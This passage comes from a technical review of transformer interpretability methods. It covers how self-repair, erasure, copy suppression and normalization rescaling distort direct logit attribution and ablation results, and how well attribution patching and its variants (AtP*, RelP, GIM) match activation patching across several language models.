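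Rushing and Nanda split each head's self-repair into changes in later heads' scores, changes in later MLPs' scores, and a remainder from the final normalization. They had expected later heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of the self-repair.

Under the scale-change formula, the remainder is positive when an ablation shrinks the scale and the existing logit is positive. Resample ablation of head L11H2 in Pythia-160M shrank the scale on 90.66% of the tokens where the head's scores were in the top 2%. Mean ablation shrank it on 98.75% of these tokens, and zero ablation on 100%.

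Rushing and Nanda also examined L11H0, another head in the last layer of the same model. Because this model also runs attention and MLP layers in parallel, only the final normalization scale can compensate for ablating the head. Zero ablation could raise the correct logit even where the head had a positive score, because the rescaling added more to the logit than the head had contributed. Both heads were chosen because they showed the effect well, and the type of ablation doesn't always matter so much. For one head in GPT-2 Small, all three types changed the scale by similar amounts.

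To estimate the size of the effect, they divided the repair due to the scale by the head's score for each high-scoring token and limited the result to between 0 and 100%. The average was about 30% in many layers of most models. They describe this figure as directional rather than precise.

Without the limits, tokens with scores near zero produce very large percentages that dominate the average. But the limits introduce a bias, because they turn every negative value into zero. If rescaling restored 60% of the score on half the tokens and removed a further 60% on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the average with the limits would be 30%. Rushing and Nanda also point out that an average of 30% could arise partly because rescaling restores more than the whole score on 30% of tokens.

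The paper's introduction describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, but the calculation gives a share of the head's score. If later components and the scale together restored 60% of a score, with the scale alone restoring 30%, the scale would account for half of the self-repair. The safer conclusion is that rescaling often hides a noticeable part of a late head's contribution, which is consistent with the 49% average error in direct scores for GPT-2 Small.

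### Neurons that stop erasing

The other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda identified, which they call anti-erasure, involves later neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by adding $-0.7x$. Deleting the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$, and the self-repair is $0.7x$. Anti-erasure requires the neuron to respond to the head, so two components that change the logit in opposite directions because of a third component don't count.

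They looked for this erasure by ablating L10H11, an attention head just before the final MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They selected the tokens where that MLP layer compensated most for the ablation and, on each, found the neuron that compensated most. On most of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct logit in the ordinary run and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the correct logit on the same tokens, so its overall score would not have shown the erasure.

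A few neurons often provide much of the compensation. When the researchers ablated L30H8 in Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up at least 10% of the head's score on more than 40% of the tokens examined. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For L10H11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens, so an analyst cannot correct the scores with a fixed list of erasure neurons.

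Selecting the neuron that compensates most out of thousands, separately for each token, also exaggerates the importance of the selected neurons. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change slightly after an ablation and that many of these changes cancel out. The top neurons' compensation can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron typically had a negative score before the ablation, so some of the other top neurons compensated without having erased anything.

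### A head that later heads erase

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced erasure between particular heads. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model that Neel Nanda trained on web text and Python code. To find out how long each component's output lasts in the residual stream, they used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

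with the stream as $a$ and the component's output as $b$. A ratio of 1 means that the stream still contains the full output in that direction, and a ratio of 0 means that none of it is left.

For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio rose to about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. It dropped to 0.12 after attention in the third layer. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed a median of 90.7% of its output over 300 samples of training text.

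To test whether the six heads were responding to L0H2 or would have written in that direction anyway, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that these heads use to compute their values, leaving everything else unchanged. The projection ratio after the layer then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the heads reading L0H2's output. The erasure may be a form of memory management, an idea that Elhage and colleagues had raised. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the components that write to it, so clearing old information makes room for new.

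Erasure makes the direct scores misleading. For the difference between the model's top two tokens, L0H2's score correlated at −0.70 with the score of the erasing output it caused. On average, the six heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. The sum over all components remains exact, but L0H2's score and the other heads' opposing score largely offset each other within it.

Janiak and colleagues then constructed four prompts that exploit this. One ends "either on the top or on the", and the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits. L0H2 has a substantial score in favour of "bottom". This score doesn't show that the head helped to work out the answer, because it stayed about the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, in 300 random samples. The same replacement strongly affected other heads with high scores on these prompts. L0H2 evidently writes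 a similar vector whatever the text, and this vector happens to point towards "bottom".

They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, so that accidental scores average out, and adding activation patching. In this case, subtracting the head's average output before computing its score would also remove most of the false signal, because that signal hardly depends on the prompt.

The previous result comes from one head in a four-layer model, but opposing outputs are also common in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighbouring layers pointed partly against each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The outputs of layers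 further apart did not oppose each other on average. If two outputs have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes 20% of the first.

This opposition is partly a response to the earlier layer. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear at 21%.

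These models erase information in ordinary runs, so erasure is not just a reaction to ablation. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, which much attribution research uses, so results from GPT-2 may understate how often later layers erase what earlier layers wrote. Because their measurements cover whole layers and all directions of the residual stream, they do not show how much of any one head's contribution to a logit is erased.

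### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also lower the logit of a token that the model is about to copy. McDougall and colleagues described this mechanism in a GPT-2 Small head in 2023 and called it copy suppression. If earlier layers favour a token that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and reduces the token's logit. Deleting the heads that promote the token weakens this suppression, so the logit falls by less than the deleted heads' attribution scores.

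Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this effect for indirect object identification. They deleted the heads that retrieve the correct name by setting their outputs to zero, and broke down the resulting loss exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$H$ is the fall in the logit difference between the two names, and $D$ is the sum of the deleted heads' DLA scores. $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in the scores of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the new final scale. If the scores correctly predicted the effect of the deletion, $R$, $B$ and $N$ would add up to zero.

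In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads normally reduced the logit difference by 0.41, about 9% of its size. Deleting the ten highest-scoring retrieval heads weakened this suppression by 0.32 logits, which repaired part of the damage. Other components restored another 0.51. Total repair was 0.97, so normalization accounted for the remaining 0.14 or so. Normalization never restored more than 0.21 logits, no matter how many heads the researchers deleted, and it slightly increased the damage when they deleted more than about 140.

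Normalization therefore accounted for a small part of the repair in this experiment. One likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues measured a logit difference, which is less sensitive to rescaling than a single large logit.

### Evidence from larger models

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the number of heads deleted so that the summed scores were similar in every model. In some versions, they held selected backup heads, or both the backup and the copy-suppression heads, at their original outputs at the answer position, which prevented these heads from responding to the deletion. All figures in the table are in logits.

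| Pythia model | Summed DLA scores of deleted heads | Actual loss | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with both kinds held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, deleting heads whose attribution scores summed to about 0.8 logits slightly improved the answer. In the three larger models, the loss was 54% to 68% of the summed scores. Part of this difference comes from copy suppression, which removed about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so there was less suppression for the deletion to undo. Other attention heads also restored less, on net, in the larger models. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of the heads' weights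 to 4 bits instead of deleting them, larger models again tended to lose a greater share of the summed scores, both in Pythia and in a second family, OPT.

The larger models still have backup heads. Holding them fixed in the 12B model raised the loss by 0.30, even though the net rise in the scores of all the other attention heads was only 0.07. The response was also spread across more heads, with 90% of the positive response coming from one head in the 1B model and from 34 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in many heads may cancel out, but they did not test this.

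With both kinds of head held fixed, the loss exceeded the summed scores in the three largest models, and was twice as large in the 2.8B model. The deleted heads must also have supported the answer through later components, which DLA does not count. The scores overstated the actual loss only because compensation outweighed this indirect support, so a fairly close match between score and loss can result from two errors that partly cancel.

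The trend applies to one task with templated prompts. Gupta and colleagues counted two copy-suppression heads in every model, but a larger model could spread suppression over more heads. The breakdown would then assign some of the released suppression to other components.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They argue that the components that seem to compensate for a deletion already counteract the deleted component when nothing is deleted, and counteract it less once its signal weakens. They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that had the same wording except for one detail.

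In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of only deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues moved their activations in steps from the value on one statement to the value on its partner. They call the position $\lambda$ a dose: +1 is the ordinary activation, 0 the midpoint and −1 the partner's activation. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

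$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component helps the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the original signal weakens. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope that reliably differed from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after the signal had disappeared would have produced a bend rather than a straight line.

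This may explain some of the variation between prompts. Setting a neuron to zero, or to its average, changes its activation by a different amount on each prompt, so the same later component can appear to compensate strongly on one prompt and weakly on another. The evidence for a single explanation is less complete. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, and studied one main task. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, all seven with negative slopes.

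Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the final scale could explain the responses, and found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the components they examined. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, which measures the effect of rescaling on the whole logit rather than on one neuron's measured contribution. In Gemma-2-9B, Ahmad and colleagues' intervention shrank the scale enough on false statements to multiply the rest of the stream by 1.08. This makes little difference to a neuron with a small contribution, but it can change the full readout noticeably.

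Self-repair can also change as a model learns. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses Rushing and Nanda's measure and reports that fine-tuning on indirect object identification steadily increased the self-repair of head L9H9 before an abrupt shift.

### Rescaling when the prompt changes

Chlenski and colleagues measured rescaling without ablating any component. They gave four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B passages with true-or-false questions, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded the log-odds of "true" against "false". The new scale's contribution to each change in log-odds was 6.0% to 16.2% as large as the direct term, depending on the model, and opposed it about half the time.

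The experiments measure different things, so these percentages are not directly comparable to Rushing and Nanda's, which look more severe. Deleting a sentence changes the outputs of many components together, and the scale can rise or fall. Deleting a late head usually shrinks the scale, which hides part of the loss.

The studies also compare rescaling with different quantities. Chlenski and colleagues' direct term includes the changes in all components, so it includes any compensation by later layers. Rushing and Nanda compared rescaling with the score of a single head, on tokens chosen because that score was high. They also measured the correct token's logit relative to the vocabulary average, whereas log-odds compare two possible answers, and rescaling barely changes them when the model is nearly undecided.

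The 6.0% to 16.2% range is therefore a useful estimate of how much freezing the scale leaves out when someone edits a prompt, at least for this kind of question, but not of how much normalization masks the effect of deleting a head.

### Ablation and the model's normal inputs

A more basic objection is that ablation can put a model into states that no input would produce. The later layers were not trained on such states, so their behaviour may reveal little about how the model normally works. Rushing and Nanda raise this objection against their own method. They had first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but repair by the final scale is a side effect of arithmetic, and they suspect that other cases may be similar.

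They suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing normalization during the ablation, or using path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen connections. Each method has a drawback. Freezing normalization, for example, excludes the change in scale that deleting the component would cause.

The objection cannot explain all self-repair. Neighbouring layers oppose each other in ordinary runs, and Ahmad and colleagues found their straight lines while keeping activations between two values the model actually produces. Backup heads also copy names in some ordinary text. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit began copying names too when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name mover heads normally read.

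This fits what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer corrects remaining errors in the provisional answer held in the residual stream, so a later head will make a correction that an earlier one did not. They also found heads that contribute less when given their own output as extra input, as if it indicated that the correction had already been made. But they regard the hypothesis as speculative, since some circuits depend on specialised heads in a fixed order, and later layers do not seem to compensate at all for the deletion of some basic heads.

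They argue that ablation does not have to measure contributions accurately to find circuits. A researcher only has to decide which components matter, and a few usually matter far more than the rest. If one head's true contribution is 2 logits and another's is 0.1, repair could hide 70% of the first, and the remainder would still be six times as large as the second.

This argument works if repair is incomplete and affects components to a similar degree. It fails in the smaller Pythia models, where deleting the main retrieval heads slightly improved the answer. A search that relied on ablation would discard these heads, even though DLA correctly identifies them as writing the answer. DLA is wrong about L0H2 in GELU-4L, and replacing that head's output with its output from an unrelated prompt would reveal the error. Running both DLA and ablation is therefore worthwhile even for a rough ranking,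 and a large disagreement between them is a reason to look for backups or erasure.

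## Tests of estimates that hold nonlinear steps fixed

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs of activation patching with a single linear estimate, so it treats every nonlinear step in the model as linear. Several newer methods also avoid the separate runs but use a different linear approximation for some steps, usually by holding part of the calculation constant.

### Attribution patching

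Suppose a component has activation $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on another, and $L$ is an output such as a logit difference. Attribution patching estimates the effect of inserting $a'$ into the first run as

$$\hat\Delta = (a'-a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

with the gradient taken on the first run. Two forward passes supply $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so attribution patching does the same job for the price of four. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, puts the saving at about 30,000 times.

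The estimates for the heads in a layer add up to the estimate for the whole layer because the formula is linear. As with DLA scores, this additivity is not evidence that each estimate is right.

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. The estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and most whole-layer outputs, but bad for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP.

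The effect of patching the residual stream is hard to estimate partly because the patch replaces the whole stream. Normalization adds to the error because the gradient is zero along the stream's own direction, and much of the change can lie in that direction when a patch swaps one stream for another of similar length. Suppose the stream is $(1,0)$, the readout direction is also $(1,0)$, and the patch replaces the stream with $(0,1)$. The readout falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient at the original stream is zero, so the estimated change is also zero. Nanda had expected the estimates to be almost exact for patches near the last layer, since little except the readout remains, and was surprised by how inaccurate normalization made them.

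The linear estimate fails at the first MLP for a different reason. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, and its later layers seem to use the first MLP's output as a second, more useful embedding. Patching this output replaces one token's vector with another's. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens and was never trained to handle points between their vectors, so there is little reason to expect its response to change linearly from one vector to the other.

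### An uneven record in robot control

The plain estimate can work much better in one model than in another of the same general kind. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two robot-control models that produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting it, and patched the attention output of selected layers in the module that generates the movements.

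The correlation between the estimates and the true effects was 0.946 in GR00T but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for π0.5 were usually too small, and some had the wrong sign. With directions reversed, the estimates for four layers were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097.

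Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear responses accumulate over the layers after the patch. Their output measure, squared error against a recorded demonstration, may also have contributed, because it is curved even if the model is perfectly linear. If a prediction is off by 0.1 and a patch shifts it by −0.6, the squared error rises by 0.24, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.12. The measure can't be the whole explanation, because it was of the same kind for both models. They tested only the plain estimate, so it is unknown whether any of the repairs below would have worked in π0.5.

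### When a frozen scale helps

Nanda suggested treating the normalization scale as a constant in the backward pass. In the example above, this gives exactly the right answer, because dividing $(0,1)$ by the old scale of 1 leaves a readout of 0. He thought the change was principled as long as the model doesn't use normalization to compute anything, but confidence neurons show that models sometimes do.

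Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, worked out when freezing the scale helps in a model that only divides a vector by its length. They compared the true normalized vector after a patch with the gradient's estimate and the frozen-scale estimate. The frozen-scale estimate is exact if the old and new vectors have equal length. It is also more accurate than the gradient's estimate when the cosine similarity between the two vectors is below one half, except in some cases where the new vector is much longer. When the two vectors are close together, freezing mostly makes the estimate worse.

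Their error formulas can be rearranged into one condition. If the patch multiplies the length by $\rho$ and the cosine similarity is $c$, the frozen scale gives the smaller error when

$$|\rho - 1| < \frac{1-c}{|c|}.$$

At a cosine of 0.5, the length can change by up to 100% before the gradient becomes the better choice. The limit falls to 11% at 0.9 and 1% at 0.99. A patch to a whole residual stream can easily meet this condition. A patch to one head barely changes the stream's direction, so even a slight change in length makes the gradient the better choice. The condition applies to the distance between whole vectors, and results along a single readout direction can differ. Kramár and colleagues did not run the experimental test themselves.

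### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

AtP\*, the method they did test, makes two other changes to attribution patching. Both are meant to reduce false negatives, which are important components that get a score near zero.

Many false negatives were queries and keys. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in the query barely changes the attention weights, so the gradient is almost zero. A larger change can move all of the attention elsewhere. For example, if a head can attend to only two positions and their attention scores differ by 8, the higher-scoring position gets 99.97% of the attention. A patch that reverses the difference to −8 removes nearly all of that attention, but the gradient predicts a drop of about half a percentage point.

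AtP\* therefore recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward:

$$\hat\Delta = (A_{\text{patched}} - A)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial A},$$

where $A$ is the vector of the head's attention weights. With an efficient algorithm for the keys, this costs less than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

The other false negatives come from cancellation. If a component adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 0.9 through a later layer, its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by about 11%, the estimate is zero. The same cancellation occurs when later layers erase a component's output, so erasure can mislead gradient methods as well as DLA.

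To expose such cases, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 36-layer model, the component above would score about 1 when its eraser is blocked and 0 otherwise, for an average of about 0.03. That is far below the true effect of 0.1, but enough to rank the component above thousands of neurons that have no effect. The average is useful for deciding what to examine, but it no longer estimates what a patch would do. Kramár and colleagues checked the three neurons whose ranking this step corrected most. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

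The researchers compared the methods on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, scoring each by how many forward passes it took to find and confirm the most important components. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients. Recomputing attention brought most of the further improvement for attention components, while the repeated backward passes helped mainly on single prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt. The plain and improved versions did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. For reasons the researchers couldn't satisfactorily explain, AtP\* did notably worse on indirect object identification when they patched in the other direction, from the working prompt into the altered one.

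### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes more of the backward pass. Its method, relevance patching, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes a model's output back through its layers, dividing it among the inputs at each step so that the total stays the same. One of its rules is the frozen scale of Ali and colleagues. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reuses relevance patching and describes it as taking the gradient of a replacement model with the same forward pass and a different backward pass.

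| Step | Forward computation | Held constant | Result in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | $(x-\mu)/s$ | $s$ | the frozen-scale gradient |
| Activation (GELU) | $u\,\Phi(u)$ | $\Phi(u)$ | slope $\phi(u)/u$ instead of $\phi'(u)$ |
| Gate | $u \cdot v$ | half of the product | half the gradient for each factor |
| Attention | $\sum_q A_{pq}v_q$ | $A_{pq}$ | gradient through the values only |

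Here $\phi(u) = u\,\Phi(u)$ is the GELU function and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For SiLU, the usual activation in gated MLPs, the logistic function replaces $\Phi$. Linear layers keep their ordinary gradient. In the experiments, Jafari and colleagues used the normalization and activation rules in every model and the gate rule in the models with gated MLPs. They did not use the attention rule, so attention kept its ordinary gradient, which has the saturation problem that AtP\* addresses.

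The activation rule replaces the tangent to the curve with a line from the origin. For a neuron with input −1, GELU has a slope of −0.083, because the curve dips slightly below zero there. A patch that raises the input to 2 raises the output by 2.11. The tangent gives an estimate of −0.25, and the line from the origin gives +0.48, which is still too small but has the right sign. If the patch moves the input only to −0.9, the output falls by 0.007. The tangent estimate is then nearly right at −0.008, while the line from the origin gives +0.016. The rule is exact when the patch brings the neuron's input to zero, and it tends to be more accurate than the tangent for large changes and less accurate for small ones.

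The gate rule halves the gradient through a product of two factors. When a patch sets both factors to 0, this corrects the gradient's double counting of their interaction. But if the patch changes only one factor, or changes both slightly, the unhalved gradient is about right and the rule gives about half the true effect. The halving compounds along a path, so a signal that passes through four gated MLPs in turn keeps one sixteenth of its gradient, while a signal that goes straight to the output keeps all of it.

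Rules that divide credit at each multiplication can also give different results for the same function, depending on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product $2\times3\times4$. If the first two numbers are multiplied first, equal splitting gives them 6 each and the last number 12. If the last two are multiplied first, the first number gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Removing any one number by setting it to zero lowers the product by 24 in either order.

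### How relevance patching did

Jafari and colleagues tested eight models on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, with the two names swapped within each pair. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and correlated each estimate with the results of activation patching. In the table, AtP is plain attribution patching.

| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
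|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
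| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons and used the same amount of compute. The median gain was 0.44 for MLP outputs, 0.21 for the residual stream and 0.02 for attention outputs, where plain attribution patching was usually good already. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. This agrees with the analysis by Kramár and colleagues, in which freezing the scale tends to make estimates worse when a patch is small.

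The rise in correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large is the most quoted result and the most extreme. A few very wrong estimates can bring a correlation close to zero even when the others are good. In Jafari and colleagues' plots for GPT-2 Small and Large, the plain estimates are especially inaccurate at the first MLP, as Nanda had found.

The result for Qwen2-7B is more worrying. It is by far the largest model tested and the closest to those people use, yet the correlation between RelP's estimates and the true effects was only 0.55 to 0.62. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit to the estimates explains between 30% and 39% of the variation in the true effects. The smaller Qwen2 model, which needs the same rules, did very well, but one large model isn't enough to show whether size caused the weaker result.

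The result may also depend on which run supplies the frozen values. Jafari and colleagues took the coefficients from the original prompt, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes them from the altered one. The scales, activations and gates differ between the two runs, so the estimates will differ too.

### GIM and redundant attention

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) starts from a kind of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two positions from the softmax shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are removed.

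The gradient misses these positions for the same reason. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ the effect on the output of a small increase in that weight alone. The gradient for the attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big).$$

The sum is the attention-weighted average of the $g_k$. If every position that gets attention carries the same information, each $g_j$ equals this average and the gradient is zero, so everything that helped form the queries and keys gets no credit.

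GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, recomputes the softmax in the backward pass at a higher temperature, which spreads attention more evenly. With attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 and the same values as before, the bracket for the first position is 0.009. At a temperature of 2, the setting used in the experiments, it is 0.063, because the third position gets more weight and lowers the average. GIM also freezes the normalization scale but leaves activation functions unchanged. It halves the gradient at three products: attention weights with values, queries with keys, and the two branches of a gated MLP.

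These changes are meant to measure something different from activation patching. Edin and colleagues compare redundant positions to two soldiers in a firing squad, who are both responsible even though either shot alone would have killed. On this view, a component gets credit if it contributed in the ordinary run, and a backup that acts only after a deletion gets none. A method that credits both positions will wrongly predict the effect of removing one of them, but it should do better at predicting the effect of removing many together.

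Edin and colleagues removed tokens from the prompt, starting with those with the highest attribution scores, and averaged the drop in the output as a share of its original value. They call this average comprehensiveness, and higher is better. They also measured sufficiency, which is calculated the same way but removes the lowest-scoring tokens first, so lower is better. They tested seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters on six classification and question-answering datasets.

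GIM clearly beat simple gradient scores. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it raised comprehensiveness in Llama-3.2 1B from 0.39 to 0.62. Its lead over AttnLRP, an earlier set of relevance rules that also halves gradients at products, was small. Of the five models tested with both methods on FEVER, GIM's comprehensiveness was higher in two, equal in two and lower in one. Edin and colleagues scored internal representations in Llama-3.2 1B layer by layer. GIM did best in the early layers, but a method that averages gradients along a path did slightly better in the middle and late layers.

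### Which frozen step does the work

RelP's success is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which removing normalization from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate. Both studies patched the whole residual stream of the same model on the same task. In this setting, RelP raised the correlation from 0.753 to 0.968, although in GPT-2 it differs from attribution patching only in how it treats the normalization scale and the activation function.

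The activation rule may account for nearly all of RelP's improvement over ordinary attribution patching. The GPT-2 without LayerNorm still had nonlinear activations, and ordinary attribution patching approximated each of them by its tangent. RelP's largest gains, on MLP outputs, don't show whether the activation rule is responsible, because a patched MLP output reaches the logits through later normalizations as well as later MLPs.

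Another possibility is that the two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one brings no benefit. The gradient along a path is a product of slopes. Suppose the slope at normalization is a fifth of the value needed to match the patch's effect, and the slope at an activation is three times the value needed. The estimate is then 0.6 times the true effect. Correcting only normalization raises it to three times the true effect, while correcting both makes it exact.

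The studies also used different measures. Baroni and colleagues summed absolute errors, while Jafari and colleagues computed a correlation, which can improve even if the absolute errors don't. Removing normalization changes the model and therefore both the true effects and the estimates, whereas RelP changes only the estimates.

Testing the rules separately would settle most of this. GPT-2 requires four versions of the backward pass: neither rule, the scale rule alone, the activation rule alone, and both. A model like Qwen2 requires sixteen, because it adds the gate and attention rules. Each version should be scored on the same prompts by both correlation and absolute error. Running RelP on the GPT-2 without LayerNorm would also help, because the scale rule does nothing in that model and any improvement would have to come from the activation rule.

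Jafari and colleagues tested their rules only as a set. Edin and colleagues ran the closest existing ablation, adding GIM's three changes one at a time and in combination. Freezing the scale alone had mixed results. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it left comprehensiveness at 0.45 in Llama-3.2 3B and lowered it from 0.57 to 0.43 in Qwen2.5 3B, but it greatly improved the sufficiency score in Llama-3.2 1B. On FEVER, halving gradients at products raised the score for Llama-3.2 1B only from 0.39 to 0.40, but also freezing the scale raised it to 0.60. Raising the softmax temperature as well added only 0.02, and in Qwen2.5 1.5B it lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.51.

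This makes the second explanation more plausible, since the effect of freezing the scale can clearly depend on what else changes. But the evidence is indirect, because GIM has no activation rule and the test removed input tokens instead of patching components.

You et al. tested the attention rule separately. They used BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, to judge the sentiment of reviews, and compared relevance scores with the effect of removing one token at a time. The scores agreed better with these effects when attention weights were held constant than when relevance was passed back through the softmax. When they switched the rule layer by layer, holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while passing relevance through attention could be better in early ones. RelP might therefore gain from using its attention rule in some layers. However,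 the version with constant attention did worse when You et al. removed tokens cumulatively, the kind of test Edin et al. used. A rule that predicts single removals well can evidently be worse at ordering features for removal in groups.

### What a correlation leaves out

Correlation does not depend on the overall scale of the estimates. If every estimate were a tenth of the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. This does no harm when choosing which heads to study, but it matters when predicting how much a patch would change the answer.

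A few large effects can also dominate the correlation. If one of nine components has an effect of 10, four have +0.5 and four have −0.5, an estimate that gets the largest effect right but reverses the signs of the other eight has a correlation of 0.956 with the truth, the same as RelP's figure for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. Nor does a high correlation guarantee that an estimate ranks the largest effects correctly. If 98 of 100 components have no effect and the other two have effects of 3 and 2, an estimate that swaps those two values still has a correlation of 0.92.

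Rank correlations aren't dominated by a few large values, but they count the many unimportant components as much as the important ones. Chen and colleagues used a rank correlation to test their linear scores, which measure how strongly each component feeds later attention heads or MLPs. They subtracted a component from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and recorded how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between score and damage was 0.72 to 0.96 in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores are a good guide to which components of a layer matter more, but they have no sign and don't give the size of the damage.

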